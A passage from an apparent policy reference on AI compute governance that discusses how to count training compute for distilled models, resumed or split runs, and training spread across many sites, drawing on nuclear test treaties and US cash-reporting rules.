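Suppose a laboratory uses the public model from the first table, with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP behind it, to write 40 billion tokens of text. It then trains a student with 1 billion parameters on that text:

| Operations | FLOP |
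|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| Generating the text | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Training the teacher, some time earlier | 4.2 × 10^22 |

The Commission would count the first two rows, or only the first if the text is publicly accessible. It explicitly leaves out the third.

New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The March 2026 amendment removed that provision and the law's other cost thresholds for models, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

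Pistillo and Villalobos, writing before the Commission's guidelines, suggest two ways to account for the teacher. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold. If the ceiling were 10^22 FLOP, this would include the student in this example. Or the regulator could lower the threshold for students by a factor of ten, to match the compute that distillation might save. The student's 8 × 10^20 FLOP would then be just under the adjusted ceiling of 10^21.

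The evidence for the tenfold figure is weaker than it looks. Much of it compares a student model's size with its teacher's. DistilBERT was 40 percent smaller than BERT, and TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller. Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But a model that is smaller or trained with less compute isn't necessarily as good. For language models, the best comparison at equal performance is MiniLLM, a 2023 experiment in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5.

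The evidence for a factor of ten at equal performance comes from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, an agent learns from expert teachers but can surpass them. A 2018 study found that a kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. "Reincarnating" an earlier agent, another way to reuse its training, took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent and 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

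Distillation can also produce a better model from the same original text, though it takes more compute. In more recent experiments with scarce data, Kim and colleagues found that even a student with a single teacher of its own size beat the best ordinary model of that size. A discount based on compute savings does not cover such a case.

A developer might also train a large teacher in secret, keep it off the market and sell only a small student. Under a ceiling on experiments, this gains the developer nothing in principle, because training the teacher is itself an experiment whether or not anyone releases the model. The rule suggested earlier for reward models would also work for deciding whether teacher and student count together. The teacher would be counted with the student if the laboratory trained it for the experiment, but not if the laboratory took it ready-made.

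This is too lenient for a ceiling on capability, because the best available teachers have already been trained. But adding a teacher's full compute would put almost every student over the limit, even one trained on a thousand documents generated by a chatbot. A drafter could require approval when text from a teacher above the ceiling makes up more than a set share of the training data. No experiment cited here shows what that share should be.

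### Checkpoints of unknown cost

All of this assumes that someone knows how much compute went into a checkpoint, but for public models this is often a guess. For a model with 1 billion parameters and no training details, the architecture formula gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP if it was trained on 20 billion tokens, and 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP if it was trained on 36 trillion, the largest amount in the Commission's examples. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,800, and the file size doesn't show which is closer.

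If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the cut-off at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP are roughly the least compute that a model in each class would normally have, so a modifier who doesn't know the true figure gets the lowest cut-off they could ordinarily face.

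A lineage ceiling needs the same caution, so it should assume a high figure for the parent's compute. Otherwise a laboratory could lower its count by losing the training log. The drafter could presume that an undocumented checkpoint is above the ceiling and let the laboratory rebut this with evidence. (The section on records covers how to prove where a checkpoint came from.) The presumption would be severe for small public models whose creators never published their training details, so the regulator could publish its own estimates for the most widely used ones. A ceiling on fresh compute avoids most of these problems because the laboratory only needs figures for its own runs.

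### When the ledger starts

A lineage count also needs a starting date. Compute used before that date is either ignored or covered by a separate rule. The compute graph proposal uses September 2021. The MIRI draft uses the day the agreement enters into force. From then on, every older model has the same limit of 10^23 FLOP per run, however much compute it took to train. European law has no cut-off date for compute. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but the models' earlier training still counts towards the total.

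An early date requires records that many developers never kept and overstates how much old compute is worth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a checkpoint that took 10^22 FLOP to train five years ago is about as capable as one that takes 4 × 10^19 today, yet old and new operations both count in full.

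A late date gives an advantage to anyone who trains quickly before it. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory that finished a run of 10^25 FLOP the day before the agreement took effect would keep the model and could apply to add up to 10^23 FLOP at a time. A competitor that started a day later could not train above 10^24 FLOP. Negotiations would probably last months, so developers would have plenty of warning.

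The drafter could start the ledger on the day the proposal becomes public, even if the ceiling takes effect much later. Laboratories would then have to keep records from that day, and all the compute used to train a checkpoint just before the ceiling took effect would count. This wouldn't remove the advantage of laboratories that already own large private checkpoints. Under a ceiling on fresh compute, they could keep running experiments of nearly 10^22 FLOP on models that newcomers aren't allowed to build. To limit that, the rule could require laboratories to register their old checkpoints and could cap the total further training on each one.

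## When several small runs count as one

Each of the twelve consecutive runs in the previous section uses 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below a ceiling of 10^22. If the regulator counts them as one run with eleven pauses, the total is nearly eleven times the ceiling. A laboratory chooses the names and start dates of its runs, so the rule needs some other way to determine which runs to count together.

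A drafter can ask whether weights or gradients (the adjustments that training calculates for each parameter) pass between the runs, whether they serve one purpose or research plan, whether one person or organization controls or funds them, and whether they happen close together in time. Each of these tests misses some divided experiments and joins some unrelated ones:

| Test | Catches | Misses | Wrongly joins |
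|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or gradients pass between the runs | A run that stops and resumes under a new name | A sweep, whose runs share only their results | Two unrelated fine-tunes of one public model |
| Shared purpose or plan | A sweep declared as two studies | Stages of one project, each with its own truthful purpose | Two universities that happen to test the same idea |
| Common control or funding | Three companies with one owner, each training a third of a sweep | Two independent firms working under a contract | Unrelated university projects with the same public funder |
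| Closeness in time | A hundred runs in one week | The same runs spread over a year | Unrelated jobs on a shared cluster |

The weights test needs a limit, because links between checkpoints can form long chains. The 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face all descend from a few parent models. If the rule joined any two runs with a common ancestor, those versions would count as one experiment. The rule only needs to join a run to its own ancestors, and it can count two descendants of a public model as separate experiments unless another test connects them.

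### Distance and time in the nuclear test treaties

Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for numerical caps. A cap like this needs a definition of one test, because otherwise a state could fire two 100-kiloton devices side by side and count them as two tests.

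The treaty's 1990 protocol supplies a definition based on distance and time. A related agreement, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), covers explosions for uses such as excavation and defines a "group explosion" more broadly:

| | Weapons test | Peaceful group explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.1 seconds in total | No more than 5 seconds between one explosion and the next |
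| Distance | Within a circle 2 km in diameter | Straight lines of up to 40 km each can link all the points |
| Limit on combined yield | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons, or 1.5 megatons if the other side can identify and measure each explosion |

Unlike a weapons test, which is defined by a fixed window, a group explosion is defined by the gaps in time and distance between one explosion and the next. Three peaceful explosions at four-second intervals form one group, although the first and last are eight seconds apart. Ten explosions in a line, each 40 km from the next, could form a group 360 km long.

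A compute rule could group runs by a fixed window or by the gap between them. With a fixed window of thirty days, a run in January and another in March would be separate. Joining runs solely because they were less than thirty days apart would group far too many, since a laboratory that started a new run every two weeks would have one experiment that never ended.

A drafter may also find the higher limit for peaceful explosions useful. It allows ten times the usual total in return for closer measurement. For groups above 150 kilotons, the other side may use a local network of seismic stations to count the explosions. Similarly, a ceiling on capability could let a laboratory do a group of runs totalling ten times the ceiling if inspectors could meter each run and confirm that no weights passed between them. This would not suit a ceiling meant to slow research, because the laboratory would still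 learn from the whole group.

The treaty's protocol also leaves little room for relabelling, because it treats every underground nuclear explosion outside the national test sites as a peaceful explosion, subject to all the limits on those. A research ceiling could similarly count any run that a laboratory hasn't assigned to an experiment towards its largest current experiment by default.

The analogy fails because an explosion happens once, in one place. Nobody can stop it halfway, copy it and finish it in another country a month later. A second explosion also doesn't build on the first, whereas a second training run can start where the first stopped. Distance between chips is therefore a poor guide to whether two runs belong together, and any time limit would have to be in weeks or months. (The next section covers runs that use several sites at once.)

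### Ten thousand dollars in one day

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which gives some customers a reason to split their deposits. Under *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count together, so $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another add up to a reportable $11,000. A Saturday deposit normally counts toward Monday's total.

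A compute rule with a monthly window would also have to specify details like how to count a run that starts on the 25th and takes two weeks.

A daily total can miss a large sum split across several days, as in a 1988 case in Treasury's *Administrative Rulings*. A bank teller noticed the same person using cash to buy between $9,000 and $9,900 in cashier's checks every day. The purchases never exceeded $10,000 in one day, but they would total at least $45,000 over a five-day week.

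Any time window for adding runs together turns the ceiling into a rate. With a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP and a thirty-day window, a laboratory could put about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP a year into a single experiment by splitting it across windows. A year-long window would reduce that total to 10^22 FLOP, but unless the rule also required some other connection between runs, it would add together everything the laboratory did that year. The ceiling would then apply to the whole organization rather than to each experiment.

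Cash is also easier to follow than compute. Deposits go through a bank, a separate business with its own duty to report, but many laboratories own their chips and can run experiments without going through another business. A laboratory can also copy one checkpoint into fifty experiments, which a bank customer can't do with a banknote and fifty accounts.

### Companies with one owner

A person who owns several companies can divide deposits among them. In *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) explains when banks should add such deposits together. Banks should presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. But a bank may conclude otherwise if, for instance, the companies share staff and an address, or if one company repeatedly pays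 another's expenses from its account.

An earlier FinCEN ruling concerned three businesses owned mainly by one man. The payroll for all three came out of a single account, and when an account didn't have enough money for a withdrawal, the bank took the rest from the others, regardless of which business would receive the cash.

A compute rule could start from the same presumption. Evidence that the two companies are not independent might include researchers who work for both, a shared compute budget, or unpublished checkpoints that move freely between them. A common funder would not be enough, so a science agency's grants to two hundred universities would not turn their work into one experiment.

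When a bank decides that companies are not independent, it adds their transactions together from then on. A compute regulator that decides laboratories are not independent could likewise add together only their future runs. This would be fair to a laboratory that had misjudged whether it was independent, although the laboratory would keep whatever it had learned from the earlier runs.

The cash rule adds together transactions carried out by the same person, even for different account holders, which would work badly for computation. If someone deposits $5,000 in their own account and $6,000 in their employer's on the same day, and the bank knows this, it must file a report. A compute rule that copied this would count together a consultant's runs for two unrelated clients. It should instead group the runs by client.

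### A run that stops and starts again

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP and stops. Four months later, it loads the last checkpoint and trains with another 9 × 10^21 FLOP under a new project name. The two runs count as one experiment under the weights test and the common control test, but not under a thirty-day window. The result of a purpose test depends on how the laboratory described the two projects.

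The drafter can settle whether several small runs count as one in the definition of a training run. A run is one continuous process, and it should count as continuous as long as training carries on from the same weights. A pause of any length would then not end the run, nor would a new name, different chips or a new budget.

FinCEN (2013) has a comparable rule for businesses that receive cash, covering both instalments on a single transaction and payments for related transactions. A dealer who takes two cash payments of $9,000 for one car therefore can't treat them as two sales. The car connects the payments, much as the checkpoint connects the two halves of the run. However, the payments end once the car is paid for, whereas a laboratory can always train a model further.

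The rule would also affect honest laboratories. This one may have considered its model finished in March, then decided to continue training in July because it had better data. It would need approval before resuming because the combined total is 1.8 × 10^22, but its March training would remain lawful.

Scher and colleagues deal with a narrower case, in which a country discovers a training run above one of their thresholds. The country must halt the run, which may resume only if the coalition's technical body approves. They have no provision for a run that stops below a threshold and later restarts.

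### Two firms and one pipeline

Runs are harder to count as one when the work is divided between companies. Suppose one firm uses 8 × 10^21 FLOP to train a model that writes mathematical exercises, and a second firm with a different owner uses 7 × 10^21 FLOP to train another model on those exercises. Each run is below the ceiling, but together they use 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the compute used to generate the exercises.

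Only text passes between the firms, so the weights test doesn't join them. Neither does common control, and the first firm may finish long before the second begins. What connects them is the plan, if they have one. A contract under which the first firm builds its model for the second firm's experiment would be good evidence. (If the second firm instead continued training from the first one's checkpoint, the weights test would join them without the contract.)

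An ordinary supplier can look similar. If the first firm sells the same exercises to forty customers, it makes little sense to add its 8 × 10^21 FLOP to every customer's experiment. As with reward models and teachers, the supplier's training should count toward a customer's experiment only if the supplier trained the model for that experiment.

To count two runs as one, someone also has to know about both. FinCEN considered a customer who gave cash to two agents of the same licensed business on the same day, to wire to the same recipient. The business knew about both transactions, but neither agent knew about the other's. If two independent AI firms split a run, there may be nobody above them who knows about both halves, and they may rent chips from different cloud providers. The duty to declare the total should therefore fall on whoever knows the plan, and a cloud provider that sees only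 one half shouldn't be liable for failing to report the other.

### Thirty groups and a published idea

Suppose a paper proposes a new training method, and thirty university groups test it over the next two months. Each group uses 10^21 FLOP, for a total of 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The groups share no weights and have no common owner, but they work at about the same time and ask the same question.

A loosely worded purpose test would treat runs by independent groups studying the same question as one experiment. A group could then exceed the ceiling because of others it might never have heard of, and no group could know in advance whether its own work was lawful. The test should therefore require a shared plan, meaning some agreement or coordination between the participants. If one laboratory divided the question into thirty parts and recruited a group for each, the thirty runs would count together,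 even if every group paid for its own chips.

This leaves a gap in a ceiling meant to limit knowledge, since the field may learn as much from thirty uncoordinated tests as from thirty coordinated ones. But the groups have not evaded the ceiling. To stop them, a government would have to restrict research on the subject, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft does, or limit the total compute available to researchers.

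The four tests give different answers in the three cases:

| Case | Weights | Purpose or plan | Control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run resumed under a new name | Join | Usually join | Join | Join only after a short pause |
| Two firms, one pipeline | Join only if weights pass between them | Join if they have a common plan | Separate | Depends on the schedule |
| Thirty independent groups | Separate | Separate, if a plan requires coordination | Separate | Probably join |

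### Bright lines and anti-avoidance clauses

A bright-line test counts several runs as one when certain facts are true, whatever the laboratory's reasons for splitting them. It lets laboratories plan, and officials can apply it without proving anyone's intentions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, lists objectivity among the strengths of training compute as a measure. Much of that advantage would be lost if nobody knew beforehand which runs an official would add together.

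But a fixed threshold also shows people how to stay just below it, as the customer in the 1988 case apparently understood. The threshold can also become outdated. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the US Treasury is considering higher thresholds for bank reports.

A general anti-avoidance clause depends on purpose instead. In cash reporting, this clause is the rule against structuring. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, a guide for US bank examiners, explains that the offence covers cash transactions of any size, at one or more banks and on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. A person can commit it alone or with others. The daily purchases in the 1988 case would qualify if the customer made them for that purpose.

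The same transactions can be innocent. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, the FFIEC tells bank staff not to assume structuring. Staff may need to look into the nature of the deposits and the account's history.

The clause also has to specify what the authorities must prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that defendants knew structuring was illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, investigators in many pending cases hadn't collected such evidence, so prosecutors had to drop those cases, and people already convicted went back to court. Congress changed the law later that year, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement. A compute clause could set the same standard from the start.

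The rest of the cash definition needs more care because it can apply to a single transaction. A literal copy might cover a laboratory that cuts an experiment from 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to 9 × 10^21 to avoid applying for approval. That laboratory has deliberately stayed below the ceiling, but it did so by running a smaller experiment, which is what the ceiling is meant to achieve. The clause should apply only when a laboratory still carries out the larger experiment in parts.

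Purpose is also harder to infer from training runs than from deposits. Few people with $18,000 in cash have a good reason to deposit it in two halves, whereas laboratories routinely pause runs, save checkpoints and start with small tests. Officials could ask whether the laboratory would have divided the work in the same way without the ceiling. They could also presume a purpose, as Scher and colleagues do elsewhere in their draft when they assume that unauthorised AI development in breach of the training limits aims to create superintelligence. Under a research ceiling, officials could presume avoidance when a laboratory splits an experiment after being refused approval for the whole, and let the laboratory rebut this with earlier records.

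Penalties can deter avoidance. Under *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* in the U.S. Code, people who structure cash transactions to evade reporting requirements, or help others to do so, can go to prison for up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases. A court can also punish a laboratory after the fact, but it can't make the researchers forget their results, which is a reason to have tests that can be applied before the runs start.

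### Using both

A clause that adds runs together only when a laboratory split them to avoid the ceiling would not be enough by itself. It would not cover a laboratory that trains a hundred models without considering the ceiling, even though that laboratory uses the same 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and learns as much as one that divided its sweep on purpose.

If the rules relied only on bright-line tests, the drafter would have to lengthen the time windows and loosen the definition of control to catch long pauses and cooperation between firms. Each change would also cause more innocent runs to be counted together as one experiment. If a general clause covers deliberate avoidance, the ordinary tests can stay narrow enough for honest laboratories to tolerate.

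Cash-reporting rules combine a daily total with a ban on evading it. A bank adds up a customer's transactions for the day without having to judge their motives, and the structuring offence covers customers who arrange their transactions to avoid a report. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to hardware, though not to training runs. They set a limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities and bar governments from breaking up clusters to evade it.

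A combined rule for a research ceiling could tell the regulator to do the following:

1. Add a run to any earlier run whose weights it continues, regardless of pauses or names, if the same laboratory carried out both.
2. Add together runs whose results the laboratory compares to choose a setting or support a finding.
3. Treat separate organizations as one laboratory if they don't operate independently. If they are independent but have agreed to divide an experiment, add together their runs for that experiment.
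4. Add together any other runs if a laboratory divided an experiment for the purpose of keeping its parts below the ceiling.

Closeness in time could limit the second rule, though it isn't a separate test here. For example, the drafter might stop counting runs after two years, so that a laboratory could refer to its old results without adding their compute to every new study. The fourth rule would still apply if the laboratory had waited on purpose.

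Some cases will remain unclear, and laboratories should be able to ask about them before starting. Under the treaty on peaceful explosions, the United States and the Soviet Union created a Joint Consultative Commission, where either side could raise questions about compliance and ambiguous situations. A compute regulator could give binding answers in advance and publish them without naming the laboratory, so others with similar plans would know how it would count their runs.

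## Training spread across sites

A laboratory can also train a single model at several sites at once. Each site does a small part of the work, so its records may show much less compute than the ceiling allows.

Slow connections used to make training across sites impractical. In ordinary training on many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups average their adjustments after every step. Over the internet, exchanging those adjustments takes far longer than computing them. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

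### Local steps and shared updates

Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. The best-known method, DiLoCo, dates from 2023 and repeats a cycle:

1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends this difference, its update, to the others or to a central server.
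4. The sites or the server average the updates and use the result to change the starting weights.
5. Every site loads the new weights and begins again.

If θ stands for the starting weights and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights at M sites after local training, the average update is:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of each earlier change into the next one and produces a much better model than plain averaging.

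With 500 local steps per cycle, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that this reduced performance only slightly in the original experiments. Sites can also compress their updates.

### One run, wherever the chips are

After the first cycle, every site trains from weights that contain the other sites' updates. Under the weights test, the whole process is therefore one run. A laboratory that merges separately trained models, by contrast, may not decide to combine them until training has ended.

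Counting each site's work between exchanges as a separate run would make any ceiling ineffective. In Covenant-72B, a 2026 run described below, a participant processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges, which takes 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Under that rule, the run would have counted as more than 90,000 separate runs.

The total doesn't depend on where the chips are. An earlier section used the example of a model with 2 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens. A laboratory could divide that run in several ways:

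| Arrangement | FLOP at each site | FLOP in total |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 9.6 × 10^21 | 9.6 × 10^21 |
| Eight sites, each with the whole model and 100 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9.6 × 10^21 |
| Four sites, each with a quarter of the parameters and all 800 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 9.6 × 10^21 |

In the last arrangement, pipeline parallelism, the sites exchange intermediate results and gradients but need not exchange weights. Their training still counts as one experiment under the weights test, because the test also covers gradients.

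Averaging the updates takes only a few operations per parameter in each cycle, so it adds almost nothing to the total.

### The largest runs so far

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was an early large example of training spread across sites. It used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each, and each site ran 100 local steps per cycle. Only approved participants could join.

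*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, open to anyone with suitable hardware. Participants took 30 local steps per cycle and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with at most 20 in any one cycle.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used pipeline parallelism instead of giving each participant a full copy of the model. Their Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days and used 330 outside machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google tested a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips don't have to wait for one another.

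| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 63% as many tokens per unit of pooled compute as a central H100 cluster |
| Google's largest test by compute | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | Average text score of 69.8, against 70.1 for ordinary training |

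The first two efficiency figures show how little time the chips spent waiting, but not how much the model learned from each operation. Covenant-72B scored close to Meta's Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks after training on about half as many tokens, but the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much efficiency is lost by spreading the work across sites.

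Google's test is a better guide because both versions used the same model and number of tokens. It found almost no loss with eight groups of chips. Epoch AI estimates from an earlier set of experiments that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the same experiments as evidence that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training in certain settings, and that it works better as models grow. The loss with a few sites seems modest and may be zero, but nobody has measured it with hundreds of sites.

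In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models overall. They are much closer to the thresholds in this reference. All four runs in the table exceed 10^22 FLOP, and Covenant-72B used nearly half of MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Larger models may follow, since *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a framework for training models with more than 100 billion parameters over slow connections.

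### Waiting, rejected updates and sites that drift apart

Spreading a run across sites wastes some of the chips' capacity, and a drafter has to decide how much of that waste to count.

Chips perform no operations while they wait, so waiting adds nothing to the compute count. But an estimate based on chip-hours will be too high if it assumes the chips were always busy. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures. Ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for training split into eight groups. If an inspector assumed the same utilisation for both, the ordinary run would appear to use 1.5 times as much compute as the split run for the same training.

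Rejected updates are different, because the chips did the work. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each cycle, but only 16.9 of those updates went into the model. If every submission took the same amount of work and the reported tokens cover only the accepted ones, the participants' chips performed about 6.9 × 10^23 operations, not 4.8 × 10^23. (The true figure may be lower, since some rejected participants may have copied other people's updates.)

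A research ceiling should count every update that a site submits, including those that are rejected. An earlier section suggested exempting steps repeated after a hardware fault, but rejected updates differ because they help to determine the result. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested a sample of the updates to see how much each one reduced the model's loss, and favoured the participants who did best. This is a search among candidates, much like a sweep. If the rejected updates didn't count, a laboratory could train at forty sites, keep the best twenty updates each time and declare half the compute. The ceiling should also count the validator's tests, but it could still exempt work that a site loses in a crash before submitting anything.

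The remaining loss is harder to see. Between exchanges, the sites' models drift apart, so averaging their updates gives a less useful result than training at one site would. Compression also loses some information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, uses a simulator to estimate this loss and convert the operations performed into "local-equivalent" compute, the amount that would have the same effect in one cluster. In one scenario with 34 sites, the efficiency factor is 0.37, so the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to get the benefit of 10^25.

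Local-equivalent compute is useful for predicting how capable a model will be, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit. A laboratory that performed 1.2 × 10^22 operations could claim an efficiency of 80 percent and declare 9.6 × 10^21, just under a ceiling of 10^22. Officials would struggle to check that claim. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and some of the scenarios have up to 250 times as many copies. Counting the operations the chips perform, as for any other run, is safer.

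### Sixteen H100s and the hardware limit

A rule that adds up the work of all sites helps only if officials know the sites exist. For this, Scher and colleagues rely on their limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with more computing capacity than that is a "covered chip cluster", which governments must place in a declared facility.

Their times for sixteen H100s, 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. At 8 bits, an H100 is rated at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so sixteen of them perform:

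16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

A hundred clusters of this size would reach 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days if coordination took no time. If their chips sat idle as much as INTELLECT-1's did, they would need about nine days. The resulting model would be weaker than one trained with the same FLOP on a single large cluster. Rahman estimates an efficiency of about 0.26 for a larger run on 101 clusters of the same speed. At that efficiency, the hundred clusters would need about four weeks to match a central run of 10^24 FLOP. At MIRI's mid-2025 price of around $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the chips would cost about $50 million.

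This would still break the draft's rules. Chips count as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Covenant-72B's participants needed no more than half a gigabit per second each, so such a run can stay well below the bandwidth limit. But the chips at its sites perform a workload together, so they count as one cluster.

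The same clause covers small runs. If four universities linked eight H100s each for a run of 10^21 FLOP, the 32 chips would count as a covered cluster. The universities would have to move them to a declared facility, even though the run is a tenth of the size that needs approval. A research ceiling that used this clause would need an exception for declared runs like this one.

The clause is hard to enforce. If inspectors find sixteen chips in a warehouse, they still have to show that those chips work with others elsewhere. Rahman finds that a site could take part in a run above 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic, which an average American household's internet connection could carry. The data would be encrypted, and the owner could vary the timing to disguise the pattern. Rahman therefore favours chip registries, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, and doesn't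 recommend monitoring internet traffic.

### The memory limit of April 2026

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit to the definition of a covered cluster. A cluster is now covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if its computing capacity is below the old limit.

The change deals with older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s have slightly less computing capacity than sixteen H100s but far more memory (4,000 gigabytes), so each site can hold a much larger model. With less memory, an evader has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, or split the model between sites and accept further losses.

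MIRI said in April that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The full study appeared in May and is included in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers. In it, Rahman again finds that an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, but estimates that the cost would rise by roughly 50 percent for a model of 10^25 FLOP.

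The memory limit would do little to enforce a research ceiling of 10^22 FLOP. Rahman estimates that a site within the limit can hold a model with about 91 billion parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training such a model takes about 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP at the same ratio would have about 9 billion parameters and use roughly a tenth of the permitted memory. The limit therefore starts to matter around the Strict Threshold, which is a hundred times the research ceiling.

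The memory limit also covers some fairly modest equipment. Seventeen A100s exceed it, although they have only about a third of the computing capacity that the old definition allowed. The definition refers to accelerator memory, while MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which consumer graphics cards generally lack. The outside machines in Pluralis-8B had about 3,100 gigabytes between them at the end of the run, most of it on cards without high-bandwidth memory, so whether they exceeded the limit together depends on which phrase applies.

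### Who can see the total

When one company runs all the sites, it knows the total compute used and can declare it, even if it rents the chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites, which a large developer might choose because no single location has enough electricity.

The training software may also keep a useful count. In Google's system, each group of chips regularly sends a central server the number of tokens it has processed since it last received new weights. Someone who saved and added up these reports could calculate the FLOP for the whole run. The final values alone would miss nearly all of the tokens, because the counters reset with each new set of weights.

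The total compute used by a volunteer network can be visible to outsiders. In Covenant-72B, participants uploaded their updates to online storage that the others could read, and a blockchain recorded their identifiers. An outsider could estimate the compute from the number of updates, the number of tokens used to compute each one and the size of the model. It is harder to tell who did the work, because an identifier can change hands. For this reason, Lidin and colleagues give 70 participants as a minimum.

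The machines training Pluralis-8B found each other through a shared directory, but each machine's entry disappeared soon after it left. Avraham and colleagues, who operated the run, used a separate monitor to copy the directory regularly into a database, which became the only lasting record of which machines were present at each point. If an operator deleted such a database, an inspector might be able to work out the run's total compute from the finished model and the token count, but not how much each participant had contributed.

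### Charging the coordinator, the contributors or both

A regulator could charge the coordinator for the whole run, or charge each contributor either for their own operations or for everyone's. The two volunteer runs show how much this matters:

| Who is charged | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, for the whole run | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Each contributor, for their own work | At most 6.9 × 10^21 on average | At most 9.3 × 10^19 on average |
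| Each contributor, for the whole run | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |

(The averages divide the whole total among the 70 known participants in Covenant-72B and the 330 outside machines in Pluralis-8B.)

If contributors are responsible only for their own computation, the average contributor to either run is below a ceiling of 10^22 operations, and the ceiling would not limit any experiment split among enough people. Some organizations would still exceed it. Pluralis Research, which operated the Pluralis-8B run, kept the first and last parts of the model, 12 of its 32 layers, on its own machines, so its chips probably performed more than 10^22 operations. An operator could stay under the ceiling by leaving all the training to volunteers.

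Counting the whole run against every contributor would be much too harsh. Someone who lent a graphics card to Pluralis-8B for one evening would be responsible for 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, most of which other contributors performed before or after that evening.

The coordinator is the better choice, because even an open network usually has someone in control. Avraham and colleagues used their own server to control who could join Pluralis-8B, although they describe Agora as a system that no single entity owns or orchestrates. The server allowed about 60 outside machines at a time and rejected 99.98 percent of more than 3 million requests. It could also exclude a machine by not renewing its credentials. The operator could have used the same controls to stop the run at a ceiling.

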